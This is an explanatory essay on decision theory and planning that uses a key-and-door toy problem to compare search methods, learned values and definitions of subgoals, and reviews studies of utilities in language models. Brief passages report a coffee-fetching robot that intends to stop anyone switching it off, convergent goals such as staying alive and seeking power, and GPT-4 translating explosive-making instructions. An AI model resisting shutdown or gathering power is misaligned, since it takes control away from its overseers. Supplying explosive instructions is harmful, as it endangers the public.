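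A list of action sequences leaves out some plans if the agent will learn something along the way. Suppose the agent can tell by looking at the key whether it will open the door. It can then try the door if the key is right and go back for the coin if it isn't, which is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 − 1 = 8.1. No single sequence of actions matches that plan, because it contains an "if", so a full forward search has to compare policies.

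This makes the list grow quickly. In an example from Huntley and Troffaes, a walker can buy a newspaper for its weather forecast before deciding whether to take a waterproof. There are two policies without the newspaper and four with it, because the walker then has to decide what to do if the forecast is rain and what to do if it is dry weather.

The habit agent doesn't search. Somebody else may have supplied its stored values, or a whole lookup table of actions. But the agent can also learn its values by trial and error, which passes the prize's value back to the key.

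Shoham and Elidan (2021), in *Solving Sokoban with Forward-backward Reinforcement Learning*, a paper about a box-pushing puzzle, give one of the simplest rules for learning them, called TD(0). After each step, the agent updates the value of the situation it has just left:

new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × value of the next situation − old value).

The learning rate α sets how far the value moves with each update. The discount γ sets how much weight later rewards get, and we can fix it at 1 here. The same rule works for the stored value of an action.

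Suppose all the stored values start at 0 and α is 0.5. A trainer makes the agent go for the key in each of the first four rounds, and the key happens to work every time.

| After round | Stored value of fetching the key | Stored value of holding the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.13 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 5.94 | 9.38 |

In round 1, the agent loses 1 by fetching the key and reaches a situation still valued at 0, so the value of fetching the key moves halfway from 0 to −1, which is −0.5. The agent then opens the door and gains 10, so the value of holding the key moves halfway from 0 to 10, which is 5. The prize first affects the value of fetching the key in round 2, when fetching it leads to a situation valued at 5. The new target is 5 − 1 = 4, so the value of fetching the key moves halfway from −0.5 to 4, which is 1.75. Fetching the key now has a higher stored value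 than the coin can ever reach.

The trainer matters because, after round 1, an agent free to follow its stored values would have seen −0.5 for the key and taken the coin, and it might never have tried the key again. Agents that learn this way have to try actions that look bad, at least early on.

The key will eventually fail, and with α at 0.5 a single failure halves the value of holding it. If α shrinks slowly enough over the rounds, the values settle at 9 for holding the key and 8 for fetching it, the same as backward induction gives, even though the agent never looks further than the next situation. But a prize 50 steps away takes at least 50 rounds to affect the first step, and Shoham and Elidan point to this slow spread as the difficulty with rewards that come only at the end.

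### Why forward search and backward induction agree

Forward search and backward induction were bound to both arrive at 8. Suppose utility is a fixed function of final outcomes, there are finitely many possible actions and results at each point, and every episode ends within some set number of steps. Then comparing every policy and working back from the end lead to the same best plan, or to equally good plans if there is a tie.

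With no steps left there is nothing to choose, so both procedures give a situation the utility of its outcome. Now suppose the procedures agree about every situation with at most n steps left, and consider a situation with n + 1. Any policy from here consists of a first action and a way of continuing from each situation s₁, s₂ and so on that the action might lead to. Its expected utility is

p(s₁) × (value of continuing from s₁) + p(s₂) × (value of continuing from s₂) + …

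The agent can choose each continuation separately, since a policy may do one thing in s₁ and something else in s₂. No probability is negative, so improving one continuation never lowers the sum. The best policy that starts with this action must therefore continue optimally from every state the action could lead to with positive probability. Backward induction has already computed the values of those continuations, because they have at most n steps left. It then picks a first action whose sum is highest, and no policy can do better. So the procedures also agree with n + 1 steps left and, by induction, with any number of steps left.

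LaValle derives his method for reliable actions in much the same way. He splits the search for the best whole plan into a choice of first action and a search for the best way to continue. This split saves some work in the version of the room where the agent can inspect the key. The coin is worth 1 either way, while the door is worth 10 if the key is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agent can compare the two in each case and get 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 − 1 = 8.1 without listing the policies.

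The proof needs each of its assumptions. If an episode could go on forever, there would be no last step to start from. If preferences changed during the episode, a continuation could be best by the agent's later preferences but not by its present ones. And if the agent scored plans by something other than expected utility, improving one continuation might not improve the whole plan.

An agent might score a gamble halfway between its expected utility and its worst possible result. If this agent has the key and someone offers to buy the key for a price that would leave the agent with exactly 4 overall, the agent prefers to sell. Trying the door scores only 3.5, because its expected utility is 8 and its worst result is −1.

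Suppose the agent now plans from the start, with an even chance that a fire alarm will interrupt it after it has paid for the key, leaving it with a utility of −1. The worst result is then −1 under either plan, so selling no longer has the better worst case. The plan to try the door has an expected utility of 3.5 and scores 1.25, while the plan to sell has an expected utility of 1.5 and scores 0.25. The agent therefore chooses the door if it compares whole plans, but sells if it uses backward induction. The independence axiom forbids this kind of reversal, and an expected utility maximiser would try the door in both cases.

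Huntley and Troffaes report that several theorists have found such disagreements when they dropped expected utility. Expected utility is enough to make the two procedures agree, but Huntley and Troffaes also prove that backward induction can work for some rules of choice that don't rank every pair of options.

### What a policy leaves out

Someone who knew an agent's whole policy couldn't tell how the agent arrived at it, as with the two programs for the vacuum cleaner. In a finite problem, a lookup table can hold any policy, including one that another agent found by regression or by comparing thousands of sequences.

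Changing the odds can look like a way round this. Here is what each procedure, in its plain form, recommends:

| Procedure | Key works nine times in ten | Key works one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Means-ends analysis, with the prize as the goal | Key | Key |
| Regression, with the prize as the goal | Key | Key |
| Backward induction | Key | Coin |
| Forward search | Key | Coin |
| Values learned at the higher odds | Key | Key, until the agent learns new ones |

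An observer who sees the agent switch to the coin has some evidence against the plain forms of regression and means-ends analysis. But a planner could work back from the prize and then check whether the plan is worth it, and a lookup table could have separate rows for good keys and bad ones. A complete policy already includes what the agent does when it learns that the odds have changed, but not how long the agent takes to decide, which might give an observer more evidence.

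Looking inside the agent would help, but even then, whether its search counts as "backward" can depend on how we describe the computation. Suda shows this by tracking the facts that a subgoal leaves out. The four facts in the room are "episode running", "has key", "has prize" and "has coin". The first subgoal, "has prize", leaves out the other three. Regressing over the door changes the left-out facts to "has prize, has coin", and regressing over the key adds "has key". Described this way, the program is searching forward in a translated version of the problem, because it starts with a list of facts and applies one action after another until the list contains everything that was false when the episode began.

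Suda proves that every STRIPS problem has such a translation, and credits earlier work by Bart Massey and Mats Petter Pettersson with much the same result. The proof doesn't apply directly to richer languages, in which a goal may require something to be false. For simple planning problems, though, it would be hard even to state a rule that rational agents must search backwards, because the operations of a backward search on the original problem also count as a forward search on the translated one.

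### When the direction matters

The direction of search can still greatly affect how much computation it takes. If there are b possible actions at each step and the goal is d steps away, a forward search may have to examine about b^d sequences. Two searches that start from opposite ends and meet in the middle each go only half as deep, so together they need to examine about 2 × b^(d/2).

With ten actions and six steps, a single search covers a million sequences, while two searches of three steps each, one from either end, cover 2,000. If we count every situation along the way, the single search covers 1,111,111, while the lecture slides *Solving problems by searching* give 2,222 for the two searches. At twelve steps, the single search covers a trillion sequences and the two searches cover two million. In the room, three actions and two steps give at most nine sequences, so searching from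 both ends would save little.

The searches also have to meet. According to *Bidirectional Search*, another section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, two searches that each follow one path as deep as it goes will probably miss each other. Searches guided by estimates of the remaining distance can also have trouble meeting. *Bidirectional Search That Is Guaranteed to Meet in the Middle* (Holte, Felner and colleagues, 2016) presents its algorithm as the first guided search whose two halves never go past the midpoint.

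Meeting in the middle also solves an easier problem than maximising expected utility, because it only has to find a route to a known goal. A search that stops once it finds a route to the prize hasn't compared the prize with the coin. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* notes that when results are uncertain, a program generally has to build the entire tree to be sure of the best choice.

Calculating values can save work in a different way when many routes pass through the same situations. LaValle's method takes time proportional to the number of steps times the number of situations times the number of actions. With ten steps, 20 situations and three actions, it makes 600 small calculations, whereas there are 59,049 possible sequences of ten actions. The saving disappears if there are vastly more situations than the agent could reach, because the method calculates a value for all of them.

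Backward search works best when the agent could do many things now but few of them lead to the goal. If the room held a hundred objects that the agent could pick up and try on the door, a forward search would have a hundred first steps to consider, while a search from the prize would go straight to the key. LaValle recommends starting from the goal in such cases. Forward search works better in chess, because the player has only one present position, while the goal is any position in which the opponent's king is in checkmate, and there are far too many of those to start from.

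*Decision-Theoretic Planning* reports a general belief that backward search works better in practice, though it also cites researchers who disagreed. Suda's experiments show that how well each direction works depends heavily on the problem and the program. He gave FF, a forward-searching planner, three minutes for each of 1,564 problems from planning competitions, and it solved 1,009. When he translated the problems so that FF was in effect searching backwards, it solved 136. Adapting FF to the translated problems raised that to 695, mostly because it could then discard situations that broke rules known to hold when searching back from the goal.

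The adapted backward version did better on a few kinds of problem. It solved 44 of 50 woodworking problems, where the original FF solved 18, and 17 of 30 problems about painting floor tiles, where the original solved 7. Suda attributes the differences to asymmetries in the test problems rather than to anything inherent in searching forwards or backwards.

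## What a subgoal is, and whether a utility maximiser has any

Unlike a regression planner, the forward searcher never lists "has key" as something to achieve. We would still naturally say that it wants the key in order to get the prize, and we might say the same of the habit agent. Whether that is right depends on what "subgoal" means, and people use the word in at least four ways.

### Four things called subgoals

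In one sense, a subgoal is a state whose value comes from what it leads to. Holding the key is worth 9, because backward induction gives 9 as the best expected utility the agent can get from there. That value follows from the odds on the lock and the utilities of the final outcomes, whether or not the agent stores it. So an agent with the best policy has subgoals of this kind even if its program is a lookup table.

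In planning research, a subgoal may be a landmark, a fact that holds at some point in every successful plan. The agent must have the key at some point to reach the prize, so "has key" is a landmark. We can find it by studying the room, without looking inside the agent.

A landmark may not be worth reaching. If the key works only one time in ten, the agent still needs it to get the prize, but should take the coin instead. A state can also be valuable without being a landmark. Suppose the agent could also get the prize for certain by climbing through a window, which lowers its utility by 5. The key would no longer be a landmark, because some successful plans would not use it, but holding it would still be worth 9, compared with 5 for the window route.

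A subgoal can also be an aim that a program represents explicitly and uses to direct its search. Once a regression planner has derived "has key", it looks for actions that supply a key. If we changed "has key" to "has ladder", it would look for actions that supply a ladder. The forward searcher has no subgoal that we could change in this way.

Finally, an agent may come to value something for its own sake after it has led to rewards many times. *P₂B*, a LessWrong post about planning, gives the example of money, which people first acquire as a step towards other things but can come to treat as a final goal. The post attributes this to agents replacing parts of their planning with rules of thumb. An agent that has opened a thousand doors might likewise start to enjoy having keys, and its utility function would then include the key as well as the prize and the coin.

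### Leaving the door open

We can test whether an agent values the key only for opening the door by leaving the door open and seeing whether the agent still fetches the key. Walking straight in is now worth 10 and fetching the key first is worth 9, so an agent that values the key only for opening the door leaves the key alone. If the agent has also come to value having a key at 2, fetching it first is worth 10 − 1 + 2 = 11, so the agent fetches the key even though it can see that the door is open.

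This misses weak attachments, because a fondness worth less than 1 doesn't outweigh the utility lost by making the trip. Putting the key within arm's reach would reveal more of them, because picking it up would then lose almost no utility.

The habit agent is harder to judge. If its stored values take no account of whether the door is open, it will fetch the key on the first day, just as a lover of keys would. Say the values have settled at 8 for fetching the key and 0 for trying the door without it. If a trainer now leads the agent straight through the open door, with the same learning rate as before, the value of going straight to the door passes 8 in the third round, and the agent stops fetching the key. The agent that values keys at 2 would go on fetching them however often the trainer repeated the lesson. (Animal psychologists have a related test, outcome devaluation, in which they spoil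 the reward instead of removing the need for the means.)

### Goals compared with utilities

So far "goal" has meant the prize, but a goal is different from a utility function. A goal divides outcomes into success and failure, while a utility function also ranks partial successes and takes into account what the agent gives up along the way.

Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, ask when maximising the chance of reaching a goal is the same as maximising expected utility. The two always agree if utility takes only two values, a high one when the goal holds at the end and a low one when it doesn't. Expected utility is then

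low + (chance of success) × (high − low),

which rises and falls with the chance of success. Haddawy and Hanks had shown in earlier work that this is the only kind of utility function for which the two always agree. We can see why by adding a golden key to the room, which opens the door with probability 0.91 but costs 4 to fetch. It offers a slightly better chance of the prize, but the trip is worth 9.1 − 4 = 5.1, compared with 8 for the ordinary key.

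The original room has four utilities (9, 1, 0 and −1), so turning them into a goal means choosing the lowest utility that counts as success. Two such goals can fit the same ranking of outcomes and still require opposite actions. If success means having the prize, the agent should fetch the key even if it works one time in a hundred, because taking the coin has no chance of success. If success means ending with at least 1, the agent should take the coin even if the key works nine times in ten, because the coin is certain to succeed.

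Haddawy and Hanks list other things that a plain goal leaves out. Someone who sends a robot to the library for three books would still like it to bring two if the third is out on loan, but bringing two fails the goal just as bringing none does. Missing a deadline slightly also fails the goal, though it may be acceptable, if not ideal.

Even so, 55 of the 67 papers they surveyed from planning conferences in 1992, 1994 and 1996 defined success as simply reaching a goal. A goal is useful because the planner can compare "has prize" with what each action makes true, which is how regression starts. A planner that has only a black box for picking the better of two complete outcomes must propose whole plans and compare them, with no information about how to improve a bad one.

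Haddawy and Hanks therefore build the utility function out of goals, adding terms for timing, partial success and the resources used. In the room this could be

utility = 10 (if it gets the prize) + 1 (if it gets the coin) − 1 (if it fetches the key).

A planner can now work back from the prize and judge unfinished plans. No plan that leaves out the prize can score more than 1, so once the planner has found the key trip, worth 8, it can discard all such plans without completing them. An expected utility maximiser can have goals in this sense, as parts of its utility function, but the axioms don't require utility to divide into parts this way.

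### What a means is worth

The most general account of how the value of a means depends on the value of its ends comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Jeffrey's agent assigns a number, called desirability, to propositions such as "I fetch the key" and "I have the prize". The desirability of a proposition is the average of the desirabilities of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition is true:

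des(A) = P(B given A) × des(A and B) + P(not B given A) × des(A and not B).

If A is "I fetch the key and try the door" and B is "the lock opens", this is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8, as before.

"I fetch the key" on its own is a different proposition. Suppose again that the agent can go back for the coin after fetching the key. Fetching the key is then worth 8 if the agent goes on to try the door, and 0 if it settles for the coin. If the agent gives probability q to trying the door, fetching the key has a desirability of 8q. A forgetful agent that puts q at 0.1 should value fetching the key at 0.8 and take the coin instead. Backward induction would still select the key, because it assumes that the agent will choose well at the next step.

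Jeffrey's rule therefore fixes what a means is worth, given the agent's probabilities and the value it places on the ends. The unconnected agent breaks the rule if it trusts the key, expects to use it, and still values the coin above fetching it. But the rule is an equation, so the agent can work out either side first. An agent that somehow began with 8 for the trip and −1 for a failed trip could solve 0.9x − 0.1 = 8 and find that a successful trip is worth 9. The habit agent does neither calculation, but its values satisfy the rule once they have settled.

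The rule also doesn't mark any proposition as an end. "I have the prize" can be true in several ways. Its desirability of 10 might be the weighted average of 12 for an intact prize (probability 0.8) and 2 for a broken one (probability 0.2). In the version of the theory that Bolker's theorem covers, every proposition the agent could rank can be divided into more specific ones like this, so there is no basic set of final ends from which everything else gets its value.

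Desirability in Jeffrey's sense measures how welcome a piece of news would be, and good news isn't always a means to the goal. Suppose a caretaker oils the lock on half of all days and switches on a lamp whenever he does. On those days the key always works, and on the others it works eight times in ten, so it still works nine times in ten overall. For an agent that is going to fetch the key, "the lamp is on" is worth 9 and "the lamp is off" is worth 7. The agent should be pleased to see the lamp on, even though it does nothing to help open the door.

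### A causal definition

To exclude the lamp, a definition of instrumental goals needs to mention causes. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose such a definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, as part of a theory of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been at least as good for it, had that other action been certain to lead to the same outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would no longer want the fire if he were getting the money anyway, but he would still want it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so the car's destruction is a side effect.

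In the room, the agent's plan is worth 8, and going straight to the door is worth 0. If someone had already slipped the key into the agent's pocket, going straight to the door would be worth 9, which is more than 8, so the agent intends to have the key. Fetching the key also leaves an empty hook on the wall. The empty hook is a side effect, because if the hook were going to be empty anyway and the agent still had no key, going straight to the door would be worth 0 and the coin 1, both less than 8.

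Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to its utility. This excludes the lamp, which the decision doesn't affect, but includes each necessary step of a successful plan. The philosopher Michael Bratman places a similar requirement on human intentions. In Ward and colleagues' example, a robot fetching coffee intends to get the beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching the robot off before it has finished.

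The exact definition also requires that no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would make the alternative good enough. This condition excludes side effects. But having the key raises the value of going straight to the door only in the circumstances where the key works, and those alone are enough to bring it up to 9. Applied strictly, the definition therefore implies that the agent intends to have the key when the lock will open but not when it will stick, even though the agent can't tell which will happen and does the same thing in both cases. Ward and colleagues want intention not to depend on success, so this looks like a small flaw.

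A key that the agent loves for its own sake also lies on a path to utility, so the causal definition doesn't separate means from ends. We need both interventions, one that supplies the key and one that makes it useless:

| Agent | Key already in its pocket | Door left open |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the key only for the door | Tries the door | Leaves the key |
| Also values having a key, at 2 | Tries the door | Fetches the key |
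| Habit agent, before it learns anything new | Tries the door | Fetches the key |

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome changes its behaviour. They prove that this agrees with the original definition for an agent that responds optimally to every change and changes its policy only for a strict gain. They apply it to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin right in front of one such agent, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for what it did. Agents that had trained with the coin in many places did change course.

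They also tried the method on the language model GPT-4, with a task much like the key and the door. GPT-4 had to make a user say "banana", and they told it that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it needed "monkey" first, and it moved on to "banana" after the user said "monkey".

In another case the method gave a doubtful answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the method implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. As Ward and colleagues point out, the extra sentence may instead have alerted the model to the subject of the text, or changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. Leaving the door open could mislead us in the same way, because the agent may suspect that somebody has already taken the prize and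 take the coin for that reason.

### Whether a table can have subgoals

A lookup table with a row for "key in pocket" and another for "door open" could pass both tests. Some people would say it therefore has subgoals, and others would say only a planner can have them. The comments under *P₂B* contain a short version of this dispute.

The post is about convergent instrumental goals, meaning goals such as staying alive or gathering resources that help with almost any final goal. It argues that they are all instances of one maxim, to bring about more or better planning towards your goal. The title stands for "Plan to P₂B Better". On this view, an agent with no obvious action that achieves its goal can leave the task to a later planner, usually its future self, and put that planner in a better position to achieve it, as an agent does on a small scale when it fetches the key.

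One commenter objected that a table can hold an optimal policy but can't get better at planning. Since optimal policies still tend to stay alive and seek power, the commenter argued, better planning can't be what these subgoals have in common. Another replied that the post defines planning so broadly that anything that acts like a planner is one. Under that definition, a table that fetches the key improves its "planning" by doing something that helps with the goal we would ascribe to it.

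The post supports this reply. It counts an agent that runs entirely on rules of thumb as a planner if the agent behaves enough like one, and it counts having better options as a way of being a better planner. By that standard, an agent that runs on a lookup table is a better planner with a key than without one, even though no row of the table has changed. But this saves the claim by making it nearly empty, since anything that reliably gets what it wants would then count as a planner. The post concedes that its central claim may look true by definition, and defends it as a useful way of framing questions about agency.

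The objection is right about subgoals as explicit aims, because a table contains nothing that directs a search, but it doesn't apply to subgoals as states with derived value. Holding the key is worth 9 on the way to the prize, whatever program chooses the moves, and an agent following an optimal table will give up the key when the door is open. A utility maximiser facing more than one step therefore has subgoals in the sense of derived value, but may not have the explicit aims that backward reasoning requires.

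### Looking for subgoals in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for derived value in large language models. They first estimated each model's utilities from its choices. They gave the model two short descriptions, for example of receiving a kayak and of global poverty falling by 10%, and had it answer "A" or "B" for the one it preferred. They used both orders, because a model with no clear preference often picks the same letter either way. Then they gave each description a mean utility μ and a variance σ², chosen so that the probability of preferring x to y came as close as possible to

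Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap of zero into a probability of 0.5 and a large gap into near certainty.

Mazeika and colleagues tested for instrumental values with 20 scenarios. Each had two starting states and two final states, with a set probability of getting from each start to each end. Suppose working hard brings a promotion 70% of the time and coasting brings one 20% of the time. If a promotion is worth 10 to the model and no promotion is worth 0, working hard should be worth 7 and coasting 2. They looked for the final-state rewards that best explained the utilities of all four states in this way, and called the remaining mismatch the instrumentality loss.

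The loss fell substantially as models got larger. It was much higher in a control that used unrealistic probabilities, where working hard made a promotion less likely, for instance. This suggests that the good fit wasn't an accident of the method.

A related test comes close to checking Jeffrey's rule directly. A model's utility for "a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028" should equal the average of its utilities for wins by the individual Democratic candidates, weighted by their chances. The gap between the two was again smaller in more capable models, and its correlation with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was about −0.68.

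Mazeika and colleagues think the result on instrumental values suggests that goal-directed planning is emerging. It is weak evidence for planning, because the habit agent would have zero loss once its values had settled. People also write approvingly of both hard work and promotions, so a model could have picked up the two attitudes separately, in roughly the right proportions, without valuing hard work for the sake of promotion. The control doesn't rule this out, because a model that had only absorbed a liking for hard work would also fit badly when hard work didn't lead to a promotion. A better test would be to make the promotion certain regardless of effort and see whether the model still preferred to work hard. The finding is also narrow, because it covers only 20 scenarios and no model newer than 2024.

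Later work raises doubts about the utilities themselves. Mazeika and colleagues found them stable when they changed the wording, the language or the option labels. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead changed the task, having models make their choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across five models and 50 outcomes, the broad ranking held, but the rates at which models would trade one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size could cut the prize's value from 10 coins to about 4. The trip would still be worth taking with a key that works nine times in ten, but with one that works four times in ten, the trip's value would fall from 3 coins to about 0.6, and the agent should switch to the coin.

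In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models will do more to bring about the outcomes they prefer. Their estimates of seven models' utilities correctly predicted 94% of further choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won, so writing well was a means to that outcome. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the entry written for the model's favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

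The models weren't already doing their best. When Zhou and Ackerman simply urged them to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. The models may not have believed in the sponsor. If so, they would be like the uninformed agent, which values the prize but isn't confident that the key will help it get the prize.

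## When leaving the key behind is irrational

An agent that doubts that the key will help has a good reason to leave it behind. Three of the five agents in the room take the coin instead, but doubt explains the choice of only one of them.

### The agent that doubts the key

The uninformed agent gives the key a 0.05 chance of opening the door. On that estimate, fetching the key is worth 10 × 0.05 − 1 = −0.5 and the coin is worth 1, so taking the coin maximises the agent's expected utility. At the key's true chance of opening the door, fetching it is worth 8, so the agent gives up 7 units by taking the coin.

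Philosophers disagree about which of these standards determines what a person ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality describes a woman who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. If her reasons depend on the facts, she has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. But her intentions and beliefs still fit together, as do the uninformed agent's. Expected utility measures this kind of fit when it is calculated with the agent's own probabilities.

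The belief itself could still be a failing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) distinguishes structural rationality, which requires an agent's attitudes to cohere, from substantive rationality, which requires the agent to have good reasons for them. Someone can believe in astrology without contradicting anything else they think. Similarly, it is coherent to believe that the key has a 0.05 chance of working and a 0.95 chance of not working, so we can't criticise the agent without knowing its evidence. The 0.05 may be reasonable if the agent has only seen a small key of the kind that fits bicycle locks, but not if it has watched the key open the door nine times out of ten.

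The agent's own earlier beliefs can reveal a mistake. Suppose it began by thinking there was one chance in 18 that this was the door's key, which would work nine times in ten, and that otherwise it was a bicycle key, which would never work. Its probability that the key would open the door was then 1/18 × 0.9 = 0.05. Then it sees somebody open the door with the key. A bicycle key couldn't have done that, so the agent's probability should rise to 0.9. If it stays at 0.05, the agent has failed to update on what it saw. Whether this counts as incoherence is more controversial, because some philosophers think coherence concerns only what an agent thinks at a single time.

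Doubt can also be a reason to find out more. Suppose the agent can read an accurate label by the hook that shows whether the key will open the door this time. If it reads the label first, it gets 9 in the one case in 20 where the key will work, and otherwise takes the coin, which is worth 1. Its expected utility is then 0.05 × 9 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.4. An agent that ignored the label and took the coin would get only 1, so it would fail to maximise expected utility even if its doubts about the key were reasonable.

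### Two kinds of short-sightedness

The short-sighted agent trusts the key but weighs only the next payoff. There are two possible reasons for this.

The agent may care only about the next payoff. That would explain why it accepts the lottery when someone offers it directly, since the prize then comes next. At the start the prize doesn't come next, so the agent gives it no weight. Such an agent maximises what it cares about. No utility function over final outcomes fits its choices, but the axioms don't require it to care about final outcomes. To argue that it ought to care about more than the next payoff, someone would need a theory on which some things are worth pursuing whatever the agent wants, which expected utility theory doesn't supply.

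The agent may instead value ending up with the prize at 10 but not consider it when choosing. By its own utilities and probability, fetching the key is worth 8, but the agent chooses an option worth 1, so it isn't maximising expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case of a smoker who wants health above all but intends, out of habit, to have a cigarette. Lighting up fits his intention to smoke, which conflicts with what he most wants.

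We can try to tell the two agents apart by telling each that the key leads to the prize in two steps. The first agent has heard nothing that affects its next payoff, so it still takes the coin. The second can now take the prize into account, so it should choose the key instead. If it took the coin anyway, we would start to doubt that it valued the prize at 10.

### A bet that doesn't fit the choice

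The unconnected agent believes that the key will very probably open the door and that the prize is behind the door, but never combines these beliefs. We can check the first belief with a bet. Suppose a caretaker will try the key in the lock at the end of the day, whatever the agent does, and we sell tickets that pay 1 unit of utility if the door opens. The agent pays 0.9 for a ticket, then leaves the key and takes the coin.

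Buying the ticket makes sense only if the agent's probability p is at least 0.9, since the ticket is worth p and costs 0.9. Leaving the key makes sense only if p is at most 0.2, the break-even chance.

| Agent's probability p | Value of the ticket, less its price | Value of fetching the key | What a maximiser would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.8 | 0 | Refuse the ticket, take the coin |
| 0.5 | −0.4 | 4 | Refuse the ticket, fetch the key |
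| 0.95 | 0.05 | 8.5 | Buy the ticket, fetch the key |

Buying the ticket and taking the coin is irrational for every value of p, unless the agent values the prize at about 2.2 or less instead of 10. An observer could rule out such a low valuation by offering the agent a direct choice between the prize and something worth 9.

A bookmaker could profit from the mismatch. Suppose a second ticket pays 1 if anyone who took the key to the door that day would get the prize. The agent hasn't drawn that conclusion, so it might value this ticket at only 0.1 and be willing to sell it for that. But the prize is certainly behind the door, so the two tickets pay out in the same cases, and the agent owes on the second whatever it wins on the first. It has paid 0.9 for the first and received 0.1 for the second, so it loses 0.8 whether or not the key works.

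Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on structural rationality, many think a Dutch book reveals an agent's irrationality but doesn't explain it. Hardly anyone will meet a bookmaker who knows their mind that well. In this case, the bookmaker might also correct the agent's mistake, because the second ticket mentions the plan the agent had missed.

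### Knowing everything that follows

Standard expected utility theory can't describe the unconnected agent, because it represents an agent's beliefs by a single probability function over the ways the world might be. In every possible world where the key opens the door and the prize is behind the door, taking the key to the door leads to the prize. The conclusion therefore can't be less probable than the premises taken together. An agent that is certain of some premises must also be certain of everything that follows from them, and every agent must be certain of every truth of logic. This assumption is called logical omniscience.

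Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show how much the theory assumes with a story about Sherlock Holmes's friend Watson. Watson has only seconds left to solve a hard logic problem, or Moriarty will set off a bomb. Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note, which Watson could read with very little effort. Reading it is obviously rational. But the theory treats Watson as already certain of the answer, so reading the note gains him nothing, and the effort makes it the wrong choice. The uninformed agent had a reason to read the label by the hook because the theory allows agents to be ignorant about keys, but it doesn't allow them to be ignorant about logic.

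Planning is on the same side of that line as Watson's logic problem. An agent with the full world model of the room has all the premises it needs to show that the key trip is best. Working this out, whether forwards or backwards, adds no new facts about the room. A logically omniscient agent would have no use for planning, so we can't use a theory that assumes logical omniscience to determine whether agents without it need to plan.

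We can't simply drop the assumption and let agents believe what they like. Someone who understands the word "and" shouldn't be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. A natural compromise is to require agents to respect obvious steps of logic and excuse them from the rest. Elga and Rayo show that no single set of probabilities can do this. Suppose A₁ obviously entails A₂, which obviously entails A₃, and so on up to Aₙ. To respect every step, an agent's probabilities q must satisfy

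q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ),

so q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ), however hard it is to see that the first claim entails the last. If the prize were behind 200 doors, with the key to each one hanging behind the door before it, every step would be as easy as in the original room. An agent that respected every step would have to know at once that the first key leads to the prize.

Probabilities that break the usual rules also make it unclear what an option is worth. Elga and Rayo point out that the second finger from the left on the left hand is also the fourth from the right, but an agent with incoherent probabilities could value using that finger more under the first description than under the second. In the room, "fetch the key" and "take the first step towards the prize" describe the same action. The unconnected agent might value it at −1 under the first description and 8 under the second, and the theory would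 need a principled way to choose between these values.

Philosophers who work with plain beliefs instead of probabilities have the same difficulty with the rule that we should believe whatever follows from our beliefs. Nobody should clutter their mind with endless trivial consequences, and some consequences take a long proof to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on structural rationality lists several ways to restrict the rule. Some philosophers apply it only when someone recognises that the conclusion follows, and others when someone attends to the conclusion or cares whether it is true. The unconnected agent neither recognises that the plan follows from its beliefs nor attends to the plan, so it doesn't break a version of the rule that requires recognition or attention. But it surely cares whether the key would get it the prize, so it is irrational if caring is enough.

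### Beliefs divided into parts

Elga and Rayo's own proposal is that an agent can have several sets of probabilities, each guiding it in different circumstances. This proposal develops an idea of the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, give the example of Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. Jack can say which apartment she lives in when given her name, but he can't say who lives in 23-H when asked. If we say he believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, he should be able to answer both questions. If we say he doesn't believe it, he should be able to answer neither. To predict what he will do, we have to say which information he can use for which task.

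They record this in an "access table", which lists kinds of situation and the probabilities the agent uses in each. For the unconnected agent it might be:

| Situation | Probability that the key would open the door | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to buy the ticket | 0.9 | Buy it |
| Deciding what to do in the room | 0.1 | Take the coin |

Under their rule, an agent should maximise expected utility using the probabilities in the row for its current situation. In the first row, the ticket is worth exactly its price. In the second, fetching the key is worth 0 and the coin is worth 1. Both choices therefore follow the rule.

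The agent would say yes if we asked it whether the key works, so the 0.1 doesn't mean that it doubts the key. Because Elga and Rayo treat belief as a feature of the whole table, a low number in one row isn't enough to count as low confidence. The uninformed agent would have a low number in both rows.

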